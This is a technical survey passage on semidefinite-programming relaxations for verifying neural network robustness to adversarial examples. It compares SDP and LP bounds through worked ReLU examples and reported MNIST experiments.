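For a single ReLU whose one input ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, inserting the greatest allowed length gives

$$z \;\le\; \tfrac12\Big(x + \sqrt{(l+u)x - lu}\Big).$$

This limit is correct at both ends of the range, where it is 0 at $x = l$ and $u$ at $x = u$. In between, it curves above the straight line joining these two points, which is the upper side of the LP triangle, so the LP is at least as tight. The two coincide when the range is symmetric around zero, because the square root is then constant.

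Suppose the input ranges from −1 to 3. At $x = 0$, where the true output is 0, the LP allows outputs up to 0.75 and the SDP allows outputs up to about 0.87. The largest true value of $z - 0.75x$ is 0.75. The LP bound is also 0.75, but the SDP bound is 0.875. If a network subtracted another 0.8 from this quantity, the LP would certify it but the SDP would not.

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) attributes the weakness to limits on the constraints a semidefinite program can express. A positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, which the paper calls factors. If each factor had to obey the ReLU constraints, the matrix would be a mixture of real network runs. But the semidefinite program can impose these constraints only on the sum, so violations in one factor can offset violations in another. Later verifiers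 fix the single-neuron weakness by adding the triangle relaxation as a constraint.

### Two ReLUs with shared inputs

The SDP's advantage appears when neurons share inputs. For example, in the two-unit network $z_1 = \max(0, x_1+x_2)$, $z_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ with both inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum of $z_1 + z_2$ is 2 and the LP bound is 3.

For these inputs the ball constraint is simply $\lVert\vec x_1\rVert \le 1$ and $\lVert\vec x_2\rVert \le 1$. Let $\vec a = \vec x_1 + \vec x_2$ and $\vec b = \vec x_1 - \vec x_2$ be the vectors that enter the two units. Adding the limits on the two outputs gives

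$$z_1 + z_2 \;\le\; \vec x_1\cdot\vec e + \tfrac12\big(\lVert\vec a\rVert + \lVert\vec b\rVert\big).$$

The first term is at most 1. For the second, the parallelogram law says that

$$\lVert\vec a\rVert^2 + \lVert\vec b\rVert^2 = 2\lVert\vec x_1\rVert^2 + 2\lVert\vec x_2\rVert^2 \le 4 .$$

If the squares of two lengths add up to at most 4, the lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$, so the bound is $1 + \sqrt2$, or about 2.41. The relaxation attains this bound when $\vec x_1 = \vec e$ and $\vec x_2$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\vec e$.

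Either unit's input vector can have length 2, but $\vec a$ reaches that length only if $\vec x_2 = \vec x_1$, and $\vec b$ only if $\vec x_2 = -\vec x_1$, so they cannot both reach it at once. The SDP, unlike the LP, accounts for this conflict. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the LP allows both units to output 1.5, while the SDP allows only 1.207 each.

The optimal matrix also shows where the remaining slack comes from. In the order $1, x_1, x_2, z_1, z_2$ it is

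$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1.207 & 1.207\\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1.207 & 1.207\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0.5 & -0.5\\ 1.207 & 1.207 & 0.5 & 1.707 & 1.207\\ 1.207 & 1.207 & -0.5 & 1.207 & 1.707\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives $x_2 = 0$, but the diagonal gives $x_2^2 = 1$. No single number satisfies both, but an even mixture of $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ does. In this mixture, $z_1$ is 1.707 when its input is 2 and 0.707 when its input is 0, and both outputs are wrong. The quantity $z_1(z_1 - x_1 - x_2)$ should be zero in each case. It is −0.5 in the first and +0.5 in the second, so its average is zero, which satisfies the constraint.

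The SDP relaxation can be loose even when every unit is stable, meaning always on or always off. If $x_1$ instead runs from 2 to 4, both units are always on and the true maximum is 8, but the SDP bound is $4 + \sqrt{17}$, about 8.12. If $x_1$ runs from −4 to −2, both units are always off and the true maximum is 0, but the bound is 1/3. The LP is exact in both cases because it treats stable units as linear. A semidefinite verifier can do the same after identifying these units with bounds that are quick to compute.

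### The gap on random weights

The two-unit example extends to wide layers. In Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper, the layer has random $+1$ and $-1$ weights and inputs between −1 and 1. The LP bound for the sum of its outputs is at least $md/2$, while the SDP bound is, with probability at least $1 - e^{-(d+m)}$, at most a universal constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$.

The proof for the SDP rests on the operator norm $\lVert W\rVert$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Adding up the ReLU equations of all hidden units gives

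$$\sum_i \lVert\vec z_i\rVert^2 = \sum_i \vec z_i\cdot\sum_j W_{ij}\vec x_j \;\le\; \lVert W\rVert\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\lVert\vec z_i\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\lVert\vec x_j\rVert^2}.$$

Each of the $d$ input vectors has length at most 1, so the last root is at most $\sqrt d$. Dividing both sides by the root that contains the $\vec z_i$ shows that this root is at most $\sqrt d\,\lVert W\rVert$. The objective is a weighted sum of projections of the $\vec z_i$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then yields

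$$f_{\mathrm{SDP}} \;\le\; \sqrt d\;\lVert W\rVert\;\lVert c\rVert .$$

This inequality holds for any weights. In the random network, $c$ consists of $m$ ones, so $\lVert c\rVert = \sqrt m$. A matrix of random signs typically has an operator norm of about $\sqrt m + \sqrt d$, because its rows point in unrelated directions and no input aligns strongly with all of them. Multiplying the three factors gives $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$.

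With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, the operator norm is about 20, so the LP bound is at least 5,000 and the SDP bound is at most about $10 \times 20 \times 10 = 2{,}000$. The true maximum is at least about 800, because giving each input the sign of the sum of its outgoing weights reaches that value. The SDP bound's advantage grows slowly with network size. At 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the LP bound is at least 25 times the SDP bound. Below a width of about 16, these two formulas are not enough to show that the SDP bound is smaller.

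The gap between the LP and SDP bounds depends on the weights being random signs, which trained weights are not. If all the weights were $+1$, the operator norm in the 100-by-100 case would be 100 instead of 20. The inequality would then give 10,000, which is also the true maximum and the LP bound, so the two relaxations would give the same result. Training produces common patterns among the rows of $W$, which raise the norm above its value for random signs. The proposition also assumes a box around zero in which every unit is unstable, but many units are stable in a small ball around a real image. On the network trained with an LP bound, which has few unstable units, the LP left 22% of the test images uncertified and the SDP left 20%.

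The SDP can give better bounds than the LP without being tight. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) still described it as unknown whether semidefinite methods could provide tight certificates for adversarially trained networks.

### Several layers and the role of layer bounds

A deeper network needs no new idea. The vector $v$ now contains the constant 1, the image $x^0$ and all hidden layers $x^1, \dots, x^L$, and each layer obeys the same constraints relative to the one before it. For true class $y$ and rival $k$, with $c_y$ and $c_k$ the output weights of the two classes, the program is

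$$\begin{aligned}
\max_P\;\; & (c_k - c_y)^\top P[x^L] \\
\text{subject to, for } i = 1,\dots,L:\;\; & P[x^i]\ge 0,\quad P[x^i]\ge W^{i-1}P[x^{i-1}], \\
& \mathrm{diag}\big(P[x^i(x^i)^\top]\big) = \mathrm{diag}\big(W^{i-1}P[x^{i-1}(x^i)^\top]\big), \\
& \mathrm{diag}\big(P[x^{i-1}(x^{i-1})^\top]\big) \le (l^{i-1}+u^{i-1})\odot P[x^{i-1}] - l^{i-1}\odot u^{i-1}, \\
\text{and}\;\; & P[1]=1,\quad P\succeq 0 .
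\end{aligned}$$

For $i = 1$, the inequality with $l$ and $u$ describes the perturbation ball. For later layers, it uses the layer bounds, which Raghunathan and colleagues computed with interval arithmetic. Without these layer bounds, the program would still be valid and its optimum would still be finite, because the limits on the pixels indirectly limit every later vector. But the hidden-layer vectors could then be much longer than the values they represent, and the extra length would allow the next ReLU's output to be too large.

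A chain of identical ReLUs makes the effect visible. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1 and apply the ReLU several times in a row, with no weights in between. The repetitions change nothing, because a ReLU leaves a non-negative number as it is, so at $x = 0$ the output of the chain is always 0. The relaxation allows more, and how much depends on whether it knows that each intermediate value lies between 0 and 1:

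| Number of ReLUs in the chain | True output at $x=0$ | Largest SDP output without layer bounds | Largest SDP output with layer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

At $x = 0$ the input vector can have length 1 and be perpendicular to $\vec e$. Each ReLU may turn the vector by some angle towards $\vec e$, which multiplies its length by the cosine of that angle. Many small turns shorten the vector less than a few large ones, so without layer bounds the output approaches 1 as the chain grows. The layer bound requires $\lVert\vec z\rVert^2 \le \vec z\cdot\vec e$. This forces the first turn to be at least 45°, which shortens the vector by at least 29%, so the output stays below 0.71 however long the chain is.

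Without these constraints, the 2018 certificates were vacuous. Bounds from interval arithmetic were tight enough to give non-vacuous certificates with the SDP but not with the LP, because the two relaxations use the bounds differently. In the LP, the bounds fix the height of each triangle, whereas in the SDP they limit lengths that the other constraints already keep finite.

In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) dispute the value of the layer bounds. They trained MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer and removed the bounds on the hidden layers. The bound on the margin worsened only slightly, and the solver succeeded far more often. With the hidden-layer bounds, it solved every problem for networks of up to six layers, but only 14% for ten layers and none for twelve. Without them, it solved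 every problem for twelve layers and 66% for sixteen.

The failures are numerical. Standard interior-point solvers work reliably only if some allowed matrix is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. A neuron with an upper limit near zero has a diagonal entry near zero, and the matrix's smallest eigenvalue can't exceed that entry. Ueda and colleagues computed how large the constraints allow the smallest eigenvalue to be, using MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. This maximum fell from about $2\times10^{-5}$ with two layers to about $4\times10^{-9}$ with eight, and was zero to within numerical error with ten or more layers.

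Their evidence that layer bounds make the problem harder to solve is stronger than their evidence that the bounds add little tightness. They compared bounds only on problems that every method could solve, which excludes most of the deep networks, and they reported the average change in the bound rather than how many images lost their certificate. The 2018 network was up to ten times wider, and the missing constraints made its certificates vacuous. So layer bounds are worth the numerical difficulty they add for networks of that kind, at least those with three hidden layers.

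### When the relaxation is exact

If every optimal solution has all its vectors on the line through $\vec e$, the SDP gives the true optimum and an input that attains it. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied when this happens. He reversed the problem, looking for the smallest Euclidean change to an input $\hat x$ that brings the output within a distance $r$ of a chosen target $\hat z$. This is a restricted version of the attack problem, which accepts any output that favours the rival class.

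For a single neuron Zhang has a complete answer. With a positive target, the relaxation is exact if and only if

$$r \ge \hat z \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < \frac{\hat z}{1 - \min(0,\, \hat x/\hat z)} .$$

If $\hat x = -1$ and $\hat z = 1$, the relaxation is loose for $r$ from 0.5 up to 1. At $r = 0.75$ the output has to reach 0.25, so the input must move from −1 to 0.25, a distance of 1.25. The SDP proves only that the distance is at least 1.146.

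The input vectors that can produce an acceptable output fill one side of a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface whose axis runs along $\vec e$. The relaxation looks for the point in this region closest to $\hat x\,\vec e$. If that point is the tip of the bowl, it lies on the axis and the answer is exact. When $\hat x$ is too far below the tip, a point on the side of the bowl is closer, and this point does not correspond to any real input.

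For a whole hidden layer Zhang proves a sufficient condition. The relaxation is exact if the original output is already within $r$ of the target, which is trivial because nothing has to move, or if

$$r < \frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)} \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert W\hat x - \hat z\rVert_\infty < \frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2r\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert (WW^\top)^{-1}\rVert_\infty ,$$

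where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. The theorem is narrower than "exact for one hidden layer" suggests. Since $r$ is less than half of $\hat z_{\min}$, every acceptable output has all its neurons switched on. On the relevant inputs the network is then linear, and the original problem is itself convex. The result still has content, because the SDP finds the solution without being told which neurons are on. But the difficulty of verification lies in the unknown on-off pattern, and here the target settles it.

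The certification problem itself is the limiting case in which $r$ grows without bound as the target moves farther away, so that the ball of acceptable outputs becomes a half-space. Zhang notes that its relaxation is often loose.

Other exactness results cover similarly special cases. In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) study DeepSDP, a closely related relaxation in dual form. They prove that it gives the exact output range of a single neuron when the midpoint of the neuron's input interval is non-negative. They extend this result to layers with a diagonal weight matrix and a box as the input set, where each neuron has its own input and the problem splits into a separate problem for each neuron.

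They also claim exactness for any single hidden layer when the inputs form a Euclidean ball, but this is not true in general. Suppose a network has two inputs, restricted to the unit disc, and six hidden units whose weights are three unit vectors at 0°, 60° and 120° and their negatives. The sum of the outputs never exceeds 2. In the relaxation, however, the two input vectors can be perpendicular to $\vec e$ and to each other, each of length $1/\sqrt2$. Every unit can then output 0.354, and the sum reaches 2.12. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) does prove a related relaxation exact in a simpler case, a ReLU layer without weights on a ball centred at zero.

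Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, allow each unstable neuron to share inputs with at most one other, provided both depend on the shared inputs through the same weighted sum, up to a factor. Even then, their theorem requires a larger semidefinite program that tracks products of up to four variables. The theorem doesn't cover the two-unit network above, because its units combine the shared inputs as $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. In a fully connected image classifier, nearly every neuron shares all its pixels with every other.

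### Why depth loosens the bound

Zhang's explanation of the effect of depth also uses a ReLU applied twice. With one layer, the output vector must lie in a ball around the target, and the shortest vector in that ball lies on the axis. With the redundant second ReLU, the first output must instead lie in the region behind a hyperboloid, where vectors well off the axis can be almost as short as the one at the tip. Choosing one of these vectors improves the relaxation's objective, so the solution leaves the axis even though the network computes the same function.

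To test this, Zhang solved 1,000 MNIST instances for each setting, using the first layer, the first two layers and so on of a trained convolutional network. He counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest. The share of rank-one solutions reached 100% for one layer and was 0% for two or more. These figures measure how often the relaxation is exact, but a proof of robustness needs only a bound with the correct sign. A loose bound can still have the correct sign on images with a large margin.

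## Small fully connected networks with non-vacuous bounds

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three MNIST networks that were trained without using it. Two have a single hidden layer of 500 units. Raghunathan's group had trained one of these in earlier work to minimise the gradient-norm bound. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had trained the other to minimise an LP bound and supplied its weights.

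The third is the adversarially trained 784-200-100-50-10 network. Its training loss combined the ordinary loss on unaltered images with the loss under a PGD attack, and gave the latter a weight of one third. The attack took 40 steps of size 0.1 within a ball of radius 0.3. The team chose the settings by how well the network resisted PGD on held-out images, so no certificate influenced them.

### The 2018 results

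The team computed every bound at $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, on the same 1,000 random test images. The PGD row gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded, and the other rows give the share that each method failed to certify.

| Method | Gradient-trained network | LP-trained network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
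| LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient-norm bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The gradient-norm bound works only for networks with one hidden layer, so it has no entry for the adversarially trained network. Only the SDP gave a non-vacuous bound on all three networks. For the two networks trained with a certified bound, the SDP bound was also tighter than the one used in training. The improvement was large on the gradient-trained network, from 35% to 20%, but only 10 to 30 images out of 1,000 on the LP-trained one. That last figure is a range because the paper rounds to whole percentages.

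The SDP left 5% of the images undecided on the gradient-trained network, 2% on the LP-trained one and 9% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was also the only one with several hidden layers, so it was the only one for which interval arithmetic gave inexact layer bounds.

These bounds were slow to compute. On a 4-core CPU, the commercial solver MOSEK took about 25 minutes per image for the SDP and about 5 minutes for the LP. Checking 1,000 images on one network with the SDP would take one such machine about 17 days.

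### The same networks in 2020

The 2018 data could not show whether the undecided images were fragile or the bound was loose. On the adversarially trained network, the uncertified images had small margins under attack (1.2 on average, against 4.5 for the certified ones). This suggested that a stronger attack might break many of them, but a loose bound would produce the same pattern. If the relaxed minimum were always 1.5 below the true one, an image with a margin of 4.5 would get a certificate, while an image with a margin of 1.2 would not, even if it were robust.

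Dathathri and colleagues verified the same three sets of weights again in 2020, using a first-order solver and tighter layer bounds from CROWN. They call the networks MLP-SDP (gradient-trained), MLP-LP and MLP-Adv. They added two networks from Salman and colleagues, both with two hidden layers of 100 units: the adversarially trained MLP-Adv-B and the ordinarily trained MLP-Nor. The table gives percentages of a sample of 500 test images.

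| Network | $\epsilon$ | Correct when unaltered | Not broken by PGD | Proved by SDP | Proved by LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-SDP | 0.1 | 97.6% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP-LP | 0.1 | 92.8% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MLP-Adv-B | 0.1 | 96.8% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 33.2% |
| MLP-Nor | 0.05 | 98.0% | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |

On MLP-Adv, PGD broke 33 of the 500 images and the SDP certified 455, leaving 12 undecided. The robust error on this sample is therefore between 6.6% and 9.0%. Because the 2018 sample was different, subtracting one year's figures from the other's would be misleading. But a stronger attack could raise the measured error on the new sample by at most 2.4 percentage points, so most of the undecided images in 2018 were probably robust and the bound was too loose to certify them.

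MLP-Adv also beat both networks from certified training, in accuracy on unaltered images and in the share of images proved robust. This is the table's strongest evidence for verifying networks that were not trained to be verified, but the comparison has two weaknesses. MLP-Adv has three hidden layers and the others have one, so the training method is not the only difference. The other two networks also date from the first years of certified training. The interval-trained convolutional network described earlier reached 86.8% certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.3$, three times the radius used here.

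### How much looseness came from the layer bounds

Dathathri and colleagues isolated the effect of the layer bounds on MLP-Adv. With interval arithmetic, the SDP proved 83.0% of the images robust, close to the 82% of the 2018 sample. With CROWN bounds it proved 91.2%, one image more than in the main table. PGD failed to break 93.4%, so switching to CROWN bounds cut the share of images neither broken nor proved robust by about four fifths, from 10.4% to 2.2%.

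CROWN gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it carries linear functions of the input through the network, rather than just two numbers per neuron. In the earlier example with $z_1 = \max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2 = \max(0, x_1-x_2)$, CROWN adds the linear upper bounds of the two units, and $x_2$ cancels. This gives an upper bound of 3 for $z_1 + z_2$, compared with 4 from interval arithmetic. In the semidefinite program, tighter bounds make the vectors shorter, which reduces the slack.

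The first-order solver contributed little to the gap. For ten random images, the team also solved the 2018 relaxation of MLP-Adv with MOSEK, considering only the incorrect class that came closest to being predicted under attack. MOSEK's bound differed from the PGD margin by 0.80 on average, and the first-order solver added only 0.10 to that difference.

The effect of the layer bounds on the LP is harder to determine. On the adversarially trained network, the LP certified none of the 2018 sample and 26.6% of the 2020 sample, an increase that CROWN may also explain. But the LP's certified fraction also rose on the gradient-trained network, from 3% to 39.5%, and CROWN cannot have helped there because, with one hidden layer and an $\ell_\infty$ ball, interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of every unit's input.

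Some other part of the set-up must have changed. It may be the treatment of black pixels, which could fall to −0.1 in the 2018 ball. If the 2020 LP cut the ball off at 0, each black pixel's range would shrink by half. That should also have helped the SDP on MLP-Adv, but the SDP's result with interval bounds hardly changed. The sample may differ too, since 39.5% of 500 is not a whole number of images. In the same paper's additional experiments, the LP figures come from the first 1,000 test images.

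The SDP's result on the gradient-trained network rose from 80% to 85.2%, more than sampling error would usually produce. A small difference between the two programs might explain part of the increase. The 2018 program, as printed, limits the squares of the pixels and of every hidden layer except the last, while the 2020 program limits the square of every activation. For a single ReLU whose input ranges from −3 to 1, the 2018 version allows an output of up to 0.87 when the input is 0. Adding the constraint $z^2 \le z$, which holds because the output lies between 0 and 1, lowers the limit to 0.75, exactly the height of the LP triangle at that point.

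MLP-Adv-B gives a clearer view of how much layer bounds can do for the LP. Even with the tightest layer bounds, the LP of Salman and colleagues proved only 38.4% of the full test set robust. The SDP proved 79.2% of the 500-image sample. Sampling error on 500 images is about ±3.6 percentage points, so it cannot explain a difference of 40. On this network, most of the LP's looseness comes from relaxing each neuron separately. (The exact mixed-integer solver proved 65.6%; the 34.4% that Dathathri and colleagues list for it appears to be its certified error.)

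### Whether adversarial training makes certification easier

MLP-Nor has the same architecture as MLP-Adv-B but was trained normally, and the SDP does much worse on it. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the SDP left 93 of the 500 images undecided for MLP-Nor, compared with 24 for MLP-Adv-B at twice the radius. MLP-Nor's certified error of 72% is a weak guarantee, though not vacuous under the 90% convention.

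The share of images proved robust is a better measure of how hard a network is to certify when it is taken over only the images that PGD failed to break, because no verifier can certify an image that is not robust. Of the images that PGD failed to break, the SDP certifies 97% on MLP-Adv, 94% on MLP-Adv-B and 60% on MLP-Nor.

Those figures still mix two radii. The LP experiments of Salman and colleagues allow a comparison at equal radii, using the full test set and a single architecture. In the table, each adversarially trained network is tested at its training radius.

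| Training | $\epsilon$ | Not broken by PGD | Proved by the best possible LP | Proofs as a share of unbroken images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.9% | 73.6% | 82% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.6% | 34.3% | 43% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.6% | 2.1% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 94% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 93.9% | 76.7% | 82% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.1% | 38.4% | 46% |

At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the LP certified 82% of the unbroken images on the adversarially trained network and 4% on the ordinary one. The ordinary network reached 82% only at a radius of 0.02. Adversarial training made these networks easier to certify, even though the training did not use a verifier.

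Some of the unbroken images may not be robust, and the ordinary network may have more such images. This would exaggerate the difference between the networks but probably doesn't explain all of it. At $\epsilon = 0.03$, among images that either the LP or the exact solver proved robust, the LP certified about 95% on the adversarially trained network and about 67% on the ordinary one.

The effect has two likely causes. Adversarial training raises the margins under attack, so a bound can be looser and still be positive. It may also make hidden neurons respond less to small changes in the image, which would narrow their ranges and tighten the relaxation. These experiments do not separate the two causes, because they count certificates rather than measure how far each bound is from the true minimum.

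Dathathri and colleagues saw a related pattern among their convolutional networks. Training against a larger radius made networks easier to verify at a smaller one with every verifier they used, but considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Mixing unaltered images into the training improved accuracy but made verification harder.

Verification-agnostic networks can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to certify. The good results of 2018 and 2020 on fully connected networks are for networks trained adversarially or with certified training. MLP-Nor is the only ordinary network in those results, and even at half the radius its certificates cover little more than a quarter of the images.

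### Limits of the evidence

The best-known result also had a favourable set-up. MLP-Adv was trained against attacks of radius 0.3 but certified at 0.1, where it has a margin of robustness. These certificates do not show that it withstands the larger perturbations it was trained against. MLP-Adv-B was both trained and tested at 0.1. It has fewer hidden layers and neurons than MLP-Adv, which should make it easier to verify, yet the SDP left twice as many of its images undecided. Other details of the training also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

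All five networks classify MNIST digits, which are mostly black and white, so the digits remain easy to tell apart after a change of 0.1 per pixel. Each network has between 200 and 500 hidden neurons, or roughly a thousand activations including the pixels. Each was trained only once, so how much the certified share would vary between training runs with the same settings is unknown. The sampling errors given above cover only the choice of test images.

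Raghunathan and colleagues chose fully connected networks to keep the computation manageable. They note that a four-layer convolutional network with similar adversarial training is more robust, with an error below 3% under PGD compared with 9% for their fully connected network. The relaxation applies to convolutional networks in principle, but the resulting semidefinite programs were too large for standard solvers in 2018.

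More recent results on deeper fully connected networks are less encouraging. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) compares several semidefinite verifiers on adversarially trained MNIST networks with nine layers of 100 or 200 neurons. The experiments used 100 training images and radii much smaller than 0.1. At $\epsilon = 0.026$, the best verifier certified 41 of the 96 images that the narrower network classified correctly. At $\epsilon = 0.015$, the best one certified 71 of 100 on the wider network.

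Boyer and colleagues write that the relaxation gets looser with depth. Their counts are not enough to determine how much of the shortfall this causes, since some of the uncertified images may not be robust, but looseness explains at least part of it. On the narrower network, one of their verifiers certified only 25 images where others certified 41, so it missed at least 16 robust images. On the wider network, that verifier certified 71 images while the others certified 56, so they missed at least 15.

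The original 2018 relaxation was too slow for these networks. On a 64-core machine it averaged nearly two hours per image for the narrower network and 13.6 hours for the wider one, and the team gave up on getting certificates from it. The fastest later version, which splits the large matrix into smaller ones for neighbouring layers, cut the average to about 9 minutes for the narrower network and 15 minutes for the wider one. Two other versions also split the matrix but add constraints, and took between one and three and a half hours.

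## Tighter constraints and low-rank solutions

On small networks, the 2018 relaxation's bound loosens with depth, and solving for its single large matrix takes a long time. Most later work adds constraints that rule out more impossible combinations of activations. Another approach keeps the constraints and searches only among low-rank matrices, which take far fewer numbers to describe.

### Putting the triangle back

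For a single ReLU, the LP triangle can be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (2021), Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues added the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite program as one more linear constraint per neuron. Every solution of the combined program satisfies both relaxations, so its bound is at least as tight as either one's.

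The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows where the added line helps. When $x_1$ ranges from −4 to −2, both units are always off, so the exact value is 0, but the plain SDP bound is 1/3. The added line lowers the bound to 0. When $x_1$ ranges from 2 to 4, it lowers the bound from 8.12 to the exact value, 8. When $x_1$ ranges from −1 to 1, the bound stays at 2.41 because the SDP solution already satisfies the new constraint. It gives each unit an output of 1.207, and the triangle allows up to 1.5. The line removes only slack that arises in a single neuron, and the slack here comes from mixing $x_2 = 1$ with $x_2 = -1$.

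The line also forces every neuron that is off throughout the perturbation ball to zero. Deleting the rows and columns for these neurons from the matrix doesn't change the bound, and it makes the program considerably smaller at small radii.

### One block per pair of layers

The constraints of the relaxation use products of activations within a layer or between adjacent layers. They never use the product of a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4. Batten and colleagues therefore replaced the large matrix with one block for each pair of adjacent layers,

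$$P_i \;\text{ in place of }\; \begin{pmatrix}1\\ x^i\\ x^{i+1}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ x^i\\ x^{i+1}\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}, \qquad P_i \succeq 0,$$

and required neighbouring blocks to agree on the layer they share. A theorem about sparse matrices guarantees that such a chain of blocks can always be completed to one large positive semidefinite matrix, so the split does not loosen the bound.

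For a network with 784 pixels and nine layers of 200 neurons, the single matrix has 2,585 rows. Splitting it gives one block with 985 rows and eight with 401 each. The 350-neuron network of 2018 benefits less from the split because its first block still contains every pixel and has 985 rows, compared with 1,135 for the whole matrix.

Making blocks agree takes computation too, because two blocks that share a layer of 200 neurons must agree on about 20,000 entries. Batten and colleagues also propose a faster version in which the blocks agree only on the 200 activations, not on their products. Its bound is looser, but never looser than the LP's.

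Batten and colleagues report that their version is about ten times faster than the 2018 relaxation. When Boyer and colleagues ran both on their nine-layer networks, the newer version was about 12 times faster with 100 neurons per layer and 54 times faster with 200. The split accounts for only part of this speed-up, since the newer version also deleted the inactive neurons. The original relaxation was so slow that its time was averaged over only 30 images.

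### Products of inequalities

If two quantities are never negative, their product isn't either. In the two-unit network with both inputs between −1 and 1, $z_1 - x_1 - x_2$ and $1 + x_2$ are two such quantities, so every real run of the network satisfies

$$(z_1 - x_1 - x_2)(1 + x_2) \;=\; z_1 - x_1 - x_2 + x_2z_1 - x_1x_2 - x_2^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Each term on the right is an entry of the matrix $P$, so the semidefinite program can use this as a linear constraint. The optimal matrix found earlier violates it, because its entries give $1.207 - 1 - 0 + 0.5 - 0 - 1 = -0.293$. That matrix describes an even mixture of $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. The factor $1 + x_2$ is zero in the second case, so only the first contributes to the product, and there $z_1$ is 1.707 although its input is 2. Adding this constraint and its mirror image for $z_2$ lowers the bound from 2.41 to $\sqrt{10} - 1$, about 2.16,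 which is closer to the true maximum of 2.

*Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) shows which products can tighten the layered relaxation and which are redundant. The algorithm adds products of the upper and lower limits of neurons in adjacent layers. For the two-unit network, these products leave the bound at 2.41. A first block with 784 pixels and 100 neurons has about 235,000 of them, so the algorithm adds only a fraction, starting with the pairs of neurons connected by the largest weights, and adds more only if the image is still uncertified.

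The two-unit example contradicts an earlier conclusion by Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, that such products only add computation time. Their proof covers only the product of $z - w \cdot x$ with itself for each neuron. The semidefinite condition already keeps this product non-negative because it is a square.

The benefit of the products on real networks is less clear. Lan and colleagues report that the share of cases certified as robust rose from 35% to 70% on networks with about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% with about 10,000. But when Boyer and colleagues ran the method with 10% of the products on their two nine-layer networks, it certified as many images as without them. The products made the computation 7 times slower on the narrower network and 13 times slower on the wider one.

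The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Boyer and colleagues had to retrain the networks from published descriptions, and 10% of the products may be too few to matter. They also took layer bounds from a strong modern verifier, which may have left less slack for the products to remove.

### Non-convex cuts

Ma and Sojoudi attack the relaxation's looseness at its source. Let $x$ stand for all the activations and $X$ for the part of the matrix that holds their products. In a real run, $X = xx^\top$. The semidefinite program requires only that $X - xx^\top$ have no negative eigenvalues, so squares can be too large but not too small. The missing half of the condition is

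$$\phi^\top X \phi \;\le\; (\phi^\top x)^2 \quad\text{for every direction } \phi .$$

If $\phi$ selects $x_2$ in the two-unit network, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so this condition would rule out the false solution. But the points below a parabola do not form a convex set, so the semidefinite program cannot include the condition as it stands.

The method divides the range of $\phi^\top x$ into intervals and replaces the parabola on each with a straight chord. If we cut the range of $x_2$ at zero, the chords require $x_2^2 \le -x_2$ on the left and $x_2^2 \le x_2$ on the right, and the false solution satisfies neither. A linear program then searches for a single linear inequality that holds on every interval but that the current solution violates. If it finds one, the method adds the inequality to the semidefinite program and solves it again. The directions $\phi$ come from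 the eigenvectors along which the squares are most inflated.

The bound converges to the true optimum as the intervals become finer and the number of rounds grows without limit, but the worst-case time is exponential. Ma and Sojoudi tested the method on networks that classify iris flowers from four measurements. The plain relaxation certified every case with 5 hidden layers but none with 10 or 15. Adding the cuts raised the certified share to 80% with 10 layers. With 15 layers, the cuts raised it to 60% when the range was divided coarsely and to 100% when it was divided more finely.

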